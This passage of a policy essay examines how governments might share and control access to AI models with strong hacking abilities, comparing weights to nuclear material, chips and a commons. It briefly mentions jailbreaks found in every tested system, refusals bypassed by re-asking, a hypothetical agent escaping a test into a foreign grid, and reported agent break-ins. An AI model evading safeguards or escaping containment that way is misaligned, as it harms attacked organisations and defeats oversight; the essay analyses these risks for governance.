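| Weights | No | Only while every copy stays secret |
| Training know-how | No | Partly; staff change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries |
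| Knowledge of a model's weaknesses | No, though a jailbreak loses its value once the developer fixes it | Only until somebody else finds or publishes the weakness |
| Hosted access | Somewhat, because every request uses chip time | Yes, unless a user steals a password or lies about who they are |

When two governments test the same hosted model, neither uses up the weights, but they may still compete for chips and for the few people qualified to run the tests.

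Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even model weights can be a commons. He draws on later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, who pointed out that copying information does not use it up, but storing, documenting and maintaining it takes labour and equipment that can run short. This is right, but most of his examples are groups that want to share what they have widely, such as data cooperatives and open-model projects. Governments that test dangerous models have nearly the opposite problem. They want to give a model to enough people to repair the flaws it finds, without giving it to everyone who might exploit those flaws.

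### Why accountancy cannot find a stolen copy

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. The IAEA's formula for missing material, applied to the developer's stock in terabytes, gives:

2 + 0 − 0 − 2 = 0

An inventory of a model's weights would show nothing missing whether or not someone had copied them. Better scales can make a plutonium balance more accurate, but better measurement wouldn't help here because the count is already exact. There is also no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant, because a thief needs only one copy and can make more.

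For the same reason, a developer or a state cannot prove that it has given up a model. Even if it wiped a disk in front of inspectors, they could not know whether another copy existed.

A developer can count the data leaving its servers instead. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing. A thief could shorten this to 50 days by compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. A cap also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive. These measures resemble the IAEA's seals and cameras more than its accounts, because they make theft harder but cannot show afterwards that none took place.

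A rival can also copy a model's capabilities without obtaining the model file. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not comment. If they are right, only answers to customers' requests left the American companies' servers.

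### An ability has no fixed quantity

A model's measured ability rises with better elicitation, unlike the enrichment of a kilogram of uranium, which doesn't depend on the inspector's skill. When GPT-5.3 Codex had five times as many tokens, the length of hacking task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work, according to a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

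Further training can change what a model can do after its release. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). An official who tested GLM-5.2 in June was therefore testing a network that Z.ai made much better at hacking two months later. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so other groups with enough skill and compute could have attempted something similar. A test of an open-weight model measures what people can do with it at the time, so the result should expire after a set period.

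Tests can also become too easy. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The institute then built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

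UK AISI published this result on 1 December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The result has large caveats, because the network had no human defenders, the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. But the institute thinks that a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve the results, so the test may overstate or understate what the models can do.

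### When the result of a test is itself dangerous

The record of a hacking test may contain a working attack, and even a list of the tasks a model completed would help a criminal choose which model to use. By contrast, an IAEA inspection report that plutonium is missing does not help anyone build a bomb.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping the repairs because some users are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But an attacker can still work out what was wrong by comparing the old and new versions of the program. This used to require scarce experts. When Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox repairs, it built working attacks from eight of them.

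Open models can now do this as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model produced one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So when a tester reports a flaw to the software's maker, attackers may study the resulting fix and exploit the flaw before users install the update. Testers should still report flaws, since somebody else may find them anyway, but this risk is a good reason to share a finding first with the people who can act on it and publish the details later.

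### Access that a developer can and cannot take back

Withdrawing a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does not take away what users have already learned from it. A customer who has found a flaw in a bank's software still knows about it after losing the account, and a rival who has collected a million answers for distillation still has them.

Hosted access also needs good safeguards for as long as it is offered. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested, though some systems had become much harder to break.

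When a model's weights are published, there are very few safeguards left to break. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the hacking tasks that the testing firm Irregular gave it in simulated attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

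Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and can keep that rule for as long as they like. The two-week delay was better than no delay, but Z.ai gave up all control over who used the model once it released the weights.

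Permanence also has advantages. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. A defender that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that a company or a foreign government will switch it off during an attack. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues for different rules for open and hosted models, because rules that depend on controlling access no longer work after a model is released. As of August, the White House framework reportedly did not cover open models.

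### How soon others catch up

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with help from spies. A government that controls access to one AI model has much less time before someone else has a similar one.

In mid-2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

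Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October, is that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on hacking. NIST puts the same model about four months behind American systems on hacking, so the two estimates differ by two or three months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across abilities in general.

The choice of test explains some of this. The security company A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, matched or beat the five closed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models are well ahead on harder work. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested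 Moonshot's Kimi K3 on attacks against Chrome, and it was far behind frontier US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It also warns that people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to run open models, which may make the models look worse than they are.

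If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, somebody will publish a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from few models, and UK AISI cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. Even so, a policy that works only if others need several years to catch up will probably fail.

### One ability for attack and defence

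Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and power-plant fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. No similar measure separates defensive from offensive skill at finding software flaws. Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, and defenders often write the attack too, to prove that the flaw is real.

The Congressional Research Service compares how Executive Order 14409 treats powerful models with how a group of exporting countries controls dual-use goods, such as sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both the models and the goods have legitimate and harmful uses, but it is harder to check who is using a hosted model and why. A customs officer can hold a laser at the border and ask who ordered it. When someone asks a hosted model about a software flaw, the only evidence of whether they own the software may be a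 few lines of text.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Firefox's developers previously aimed only to make attacks too expensive for most attackers, but they now think they can find the flaws themselves. That is plausible for a well-staffed company that has the source code, can search it before release and updates most users automatically.

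A hospital has none of these advantages. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because the ability to find flaws helps whoever acts on them sooner. Whether that is the attacker or the defender may differ between a browser and a hospital scanner.

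### What early access shares

Early access mostly gives partners time to use an ability that attackers lack, because the partners will usually be able to buy the model later or download something like it. Governments and companies nevertheless describe early access as sharing a model.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 200 vetted organisations for defensive work, beginning in April 2026. By late May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. If each flaw took one working day to repair, each organisation would have an average of 50 days of work. Large software companies can manage this in a few months, but the flaws will not be evenly spread, and some of the most widely used software depends on a few volunteers.

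Users then have to install the repairs. In *A year to fix security*, a post on a personal site, jyn credits Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, with doing a lot of good, but argues that the lead they provided is running out. jyn points to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller open model that someone with modest savings could run day and night. The post probably understates how much human help such a model needs, since the full GLM-5.3 failed many of Irregular's scenarios.

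Unlike weights, time is scarce. If government testers take the full 30 days under Executive Order 14409, and the partners have to wait while rivals keep working, the test would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. This is a good reason to let the most important defenders begin during the government's test. Some of the delay may not shorten the lead, because a rival that depends on distillation cannot start until it has access to the model.

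One partner's use of the lead over attackers can also leave less time for another, as one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest in a badly run fishery. Suppose a bank and a hospital rely on the same free software. The bank finds a flaw, and the software's maintainers publish a repair on Monday. The bank installs it that night, but the hospital needs six weeks to check that it won't interfere with medical equipment. During those six weeks, an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw and use it to break into the hospital's systems.

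### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets Ostrom's principles as ways to reduce destructive competition inside a group. Such competition was the main problem on the pasture at Törbel. Partners in an early-access scheme face some of it too, as the bank and the hospital show, but the worst danger comes from people outside the group.

A group that shares a capability can still set clear boundaries on its membership, but mostly not on the capability itself. A developer can keep a list of partners and remove one, but it cannot list the copies of a model whose weights it has published. Controlling its own model also does not restrict a competitor's equally capable one.

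Rules on use need to change. Törbel limited how much each family took, but limiting how many flaws a defender may find makes little sense unless chips are scarce. A better rule would cover the purpose of the work and when flaws are disclosed, allowing more time for repairs that hospitals have to install than for those that browsers install automatically. Ostrom's idea that benefits should match contributions still applies well. A bank that gets a model early could be required to report the flaws it finds in shared software and help pay for the repairs.

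The present schemes largely fail to meet the principle that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Everyone who uses a computer has a stake in who gets a hacking model first, but the American criteria are secret. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle is what most sharply separates a commons from a company or a regulator. By that standard, the present schemes are not commons, because a developer or a security agency sets the terms. Hospitals and small software projects could still be represented when those terms are set.

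Monitoring works when the model is hosted, because a log can show who asked what, but it fails once the weights are on private machines. In Ostrom's account, monitors are also accountable to the people who use the resource. With hosted models, the developer usually keeps the logs, so partners would need their own auditor to check that the developer applied the rules equally.

Penalties that start small and escalate suit minor breaches. A partner whose employee shares a password could get a warning, then lose access for a month, then be removed from the scheme. A village can likewise forgive a family's first extra cow on the shared pasture because the grass grows back. Escalating penalties are no use for leaked model weights, because the first leak does nearly all the damage.

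Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes matter more for a shared capability than for a shared pasture. If two partners disagree about when to publish a repair, a six-month arbitration could last longer than the lead they are arguing about. The arbitrator may also need a security clearance.

The freedom to organise without interference needs changing, because no government is likely to promise never to step in when a model could damage national security. Anthropic set up Glasswing on its own initiative, but the Commerce Department's June order then cut off access to Mythos 5, including for defenders. A government could still promise to give defenders notice and reasons.

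Nested groups can still work if each layer passes down repairs but not the model itself. A national agency could work with an association of hospitals, which could then help each hospital install the repairs it needs. If every layer held a copy of the model's weights, each would be another place to steal them from.

### Counting chips instead

Even so, one could object that a file of weights does nothing by itself. Using an ability on a large scale takes chips and electricity, which are rival, excludable and countable. So a government that cannot count copies of the weights might instead count the machines that run them.

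The reply is strong for the largest uses. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours. If a similar model has 100 billion active parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token, one attack takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations. Running 10,000 attacks at once would need roughly 6,600 H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed, though reusing earlier calculations could reduce this. An operator would have trouble hiding that many chips from a serious inspection system, and export controls could stop some buyers from getting them.

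A single attack might need only one copy of a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the two-terabyte model. The American rule on renting chips abroad begins to apply at about 750 H100s, enough to hold 30 copies. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and would fit on eight chips at two bytes per parameter, or on two if compressed to half a byte. No government could plausibly inspect every group of eight chips.

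A successful criminal gang could afford the runs too. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 10,000 would cost $1.68 million. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at another simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far. The gang could also spread the work over many cloud accounts or use stolen ones.

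Counting chips helps least when an attacker needs only a few answers from a model. Getting help with one step in making a pathogen, for example, may take only an afternoon on a small machine. The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Limits on chips can therefore delay mass use of a new ability, which gives defenders more time, but they cannot keep the ability from a patient attacker.

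## How can several governments share access?

When an AI ability can spread within months, every country whose hospitals and power stations are connected to the internet needs time to prepare. Most frontier developers are American, so other governments get that time only if an American company shows them its model early and the US government does not object. Britain has probably come closest to regular early access, but in September 2026 it learned that this access could easily stop.

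### Britain's access to American models

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Belfield quotes the agreement's promise to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. By the end of that year the institutes had gone further and tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

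Because the models belong to companies, two governments cannot do much by promising each other access, and each institute still needed the developer's consent. The announcement did not cover cases where the developer is willing to share but one of the governments objects.

That case arose in 2026. On 16 June, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the Commerce Department's 12 June order against the two models made no exception for allied governments' testers.

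Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, went only to American organisations. According to Mint, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

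Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI could presumably still test launched models as an ordinary customer, but it stood to lose access to models in the weeks before release and to versions with reduced safeguards.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". If so, American agencies must have finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough to leave Britain some time. Or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. It's also unclear whether the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the two, but Business Standard reports that Anthropic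 gave no explanation.

Letting the developer's home government test first makes some sense, since a dangerous finding can leak from any organisation that has it. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel. Suppose an American developer finishes a model 45 days before its planned release, and the American review takes 30 days. Britain then gets 15 days, or one day if the review overruns by two weeks. If both institutes start together, Britain gets all 45 days, and the main extra resource needed is computing time.

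The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

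Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Britain had already been without Mythos 5.1 for some time by then. UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so it has continued to receive new OpenAI models, though the results don't show how early it got the model.

### Testing other countries' technology

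Britain regained its access through lobbying. Narayan credited a meeting between AI developers and King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This was good diplomacy, but a country cannot count on such meetings each time it needs access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

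The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says Britain is home to no major AI developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. The reported request shows how much that could matter, because Washington only had to ask two companies and did not need to change British law or get London's agreement.

A British law requiring developers to submit their models would not overcome an American ban on sharing them. A developer subject to both would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market, and would probably stay out.

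Building its own frontier models would make Britain more independent, but at enormous cost. The government is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware, according to the minister in the Lords. In a white paper summarised by the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski consider it all but impossible to compete directly with America and China, and look for cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action.

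Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to make itself useful in ways that depend less on early access. For example, it could help British testing firms win contracts or study how to verify what AI agents have done. They also suggest Britain could be an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. These are sensible plans for an institute with scarce skills. But an institute that sees new models only after release would gradually lose some of the experience that makes its advice valuable, so this work is better as an addition to early access than as a replacement.

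### What governments share without sharing models

Most cooperation between institutes does not involve restricted models. Britain and Australia signed a typical memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Their institutes agreed to share information about what frontier models can do and work on common testing methods, and they may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. This announcement does not mention access to models, unlike the announcement of the 2024 agreement with the United States. UK AISI has also had a research partnership with Inria, France's national computing institute, since February 2024.

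A wider group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and another examined agents. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so no developer had to share confidential material with a foreign government.

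Institutes that give an agent different token budgets can reach very different conclusions about the same model. Institutes that use the same methods can make better use of each other's results, and a small country could then rely partly on tests that it lacked the access or staff to run. UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, helps institutes use the same methods, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it.

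However, a government can't use a shared method to find out what a model will do if it has no access to that model. If Britain warned Australia that a new model was unusually good at breaking into power companies' systems, Australia could tell its power companies to fix security flaws sooner. But Australia would still have to trust Britain's account of the danger, and Britain might need the developer's permission to pass on the details.

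Anthropic had told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Britain's European partners, including the European Commission's AI Office, had no access either. The Commission has a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, but the AI Act applies to models on the EU market. A developer that offers a model only to Americans can therefore probably keep it from European officials without breaking European law.

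### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China share much less than the United States and Britain do, but they have agreed to talk. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence.

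An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers see an attack from American servers but cannot tell whether the American government ordered it. An American official could call to explain what happened, which servers were involved and how to block them.

A government that had launched a real attack could make the same call, so the explanation would need details that Chinese engineers could check in their own records. The governments would also have to agree on what to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

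The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Methods for measuring how often a model deceives its users would be easy to share, because they don't help anyone build a weapon. Elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability in a biology test, might help someone build one, and the most effective techniques are often the most dangerous to share.

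Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The military promise is welcome, but neither country has an obvious way to check whether the other's officers weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

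The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the meeting between Trump and Xi. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. China objected to those rules but did not call off the meeting, so a dispute over chips need not end talks about safety. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

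### Proposals for lasting institutions

Some researchers want to go well beyond memoranda and hotlines. The table lists six proposals. The first four come from a 2024 paper by Belfield, which presents them as institutions that could reinforce one another.

| Proposal | Who joins | What they give up | What they receive | How others could notice cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible national rules | Countries with frontier developers | Developers' freedom to train and release without review | Early knowledge of large training runs; chips for developers that comply | Reports on chip use, random checks and audits |
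| International AI Agency | Allies first, then other countries | Some control over standards; eventually, privacy in data centres | Assurance about other countries, and help with research and access | Published documents compared with test results, remote monitoring and visits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that sell or buy advanced chips | Sales to outsiders; freedom to ignore the agency's rules | Advanced chips | A chip register, records of each transfer and random audits |
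| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Separate frontier projects | A share in a joint project that few could afford alone | Partners' staff on site, plus chip checks elsewhere |
| Joint laboratory on CERN's model | Any country that contributes | Money and, in stricter versions, the right to build rival models | Computing power and research results | Open publication, or chip checks if rivals are banned |
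| Verified compute limits | At least the United States and China | Training runs above the limit | Confidence that rivals have stopped too | Registers, signed records from chips, and inspections |

Belfield's national rules would get stricter in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government before a large training run, later submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. Companies that refused could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run, but it could equally be busy with a lawful job, so auditors would also need to know what the operator had declared.

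Belfield built these proposals partly on American reporting requirements that Trump revoked four months after the paper appeared. The EU still requires notice of large training runs, but Belfield's claim that the first steps had already been taken looks weaker now than it did in 2024.

The International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help its members benefit from AI. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised, and whether independent tests matched their claims. Remote monitoring and data centre visits would come later. Belfield contrasts this with an earlier proposal for a body that would certify countries instead of checking companies and data centres itself, much as the international aviation organisation assesses national regulators. That would be less intrusive, but it would rely on each government to inspect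 its own companies honestly, and a government racing a rival has a reason to be lenient.

The Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to join, because only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The chips would play roughly the role that civilian nuclear technology plays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pressure would work only while the members control the supply of chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while they built up their own chip industry, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". If Chinese companies catch up, countries outside the agreement could buy from China.

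### A shared project

In Belfield's last proposal, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a few highly secure facilities. They would start with a pilot, increase spending if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. His main practical argument is cost. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford.

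Britain's experience in September supports such a partnership, because an ally that owned part of a model would be in a stronger position than one that depended on a company's goodwill. But ownership would not be enough if all the computers were in the United States, where a single letter from the Commerce Department could shut out foreign staff. Allies would need something like the equal vote that Urenco's three governments have over exports, and a promise of access that no single member could suspend.

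The United States' reasons for agreeing are less clear, because the leading companies are already American. Allies could offer money, electricity and control over parts of the supply chain, such as the Dutch machines used to make the most advanced chips. These are useful, but perhaps not enough to persuade the United States to give allies a veto.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" can mean different things. One is an open laboratory that would give scientists from many countries shared computers and publish what they found. Such a laboratory would suit research on testing methods or medical uses, and countries would have little reason to cheat because they could read the results anyway. It would be poorly suited to studying models that can break into power companies' computer systems, because it would publish its findings.

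In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter version, a closed laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. If it worked, this would end the race between developers, but it would also put a great deal of power in one place. Members would also need the same inspections as under an agreement to limit computing power, in order to detect secret projects outside the consortium.

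### How much hidden computing power would matter?

Under a verified compute limit, governments would declare their advanced chips, and inspectors would check that nobody used them for a training run above an agreed size. The number of hidden chips that would matter, the counterpart of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, depends on the limit and on how long a secret run could go unnoticed:

hidden chips needed ≈ limit in FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds before discovery)

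If inspectors would discover a hidden site within six months and each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a cheater would need about 1,600 chips to reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP before being discovered. It would need 16,000 chips for a limit of 10^26 and 160 for a limit of 10^24.

A site with 1,600 H100s would draw roughly two megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory, so inspectors who looked only at power use could easily miss it. They would have to rely mainly on the register. In a country with 880,000 advanced chips, the number that American officials have approved for Chinese buyers, 1,600 is less than 0.2% of the total. A perfect register would show that they were missing, because chips can be counted individually, but operators scrap broken chips and lose paperwork, so a real one might well contain that many innocent discrepancies. The register would also have to include Chinese-made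 chips, whose makers don't report to Washington.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If training efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model that needs 1,600 chips today would need only about 180 in two years. A country could accept this for a treaty meant to gain a few years, but a treaty meant to last decades would need much better inspections or an entirely different kind of check.

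### Rivalry, secrecy and the countries left out

Even a small stock of chips matters because governments currently have strong reasons to cheat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Agreement is difficult even among allies. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to develop a single set of global principles for frontier AI, but Trump has already dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

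Belfield replies that governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten their security, and that independent tests will gradually show how serious the danger is. This is partly persuasive, since the dialogue between Washington and Beijing followed a summer of alarming incidents. But evidence of danger can also make a government less willing to share its models. In September the American official justified keeping new models from Britain by saying that American systems had to be secured first. If a test proves that a model can break into foreign networks, its home government has reason both to limit the risk and to keep the model for itself.

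Secrecy makes inspections difficult even between governments that want an agreement. Inspectors who can examine a training run closely enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy it. Belfield acknowledges this risk and wants pilot projects to find inspection methods that do not spread sensitive information. Tests in secure enclaves are a promising start, but American and Chinese officials would both have to trust the hardware, and each side would have good reason to suspect a chip designed by the other.

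Critics of the nuclear analogy also object that software is intangible. Belfield answers that inspectors would watch the training, which needs expensive machines and a lot of electricity. That is a good answer for models that nobody has trained yet, but it offers no way to control a model whose weights are already public.

The chip agreement would be hardest on poorer countries. A government might fail certification because it could not afford a regulator. Its universities and companies would then lose access to advanced chips, even though nobody there was training a frontier model. The government would also have had little say in the standards. Belfield's main answer is to give the agency a duty to spread the benefits, which he borrows from the IAEA. He points to ideas the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit had considered, including a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and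 a scheme to pay for computers in developing countries. An exemption for small purchases would probably help more, because it would not depend on donors.

Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or even decades to build. He notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research and small power reactors. About 92% of UN members now belong to the agency. But the IAEA had time to learn because uranium enrichment stayed difficult, while open models now follow closed ones within months. Belfield argues that governments can start with small steps and build on them. He suggests, for example, a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, which would follow up on companies' promises between meetings. This would need no inspectors or new chips, and governments could set it up before they agreed on anything harder.
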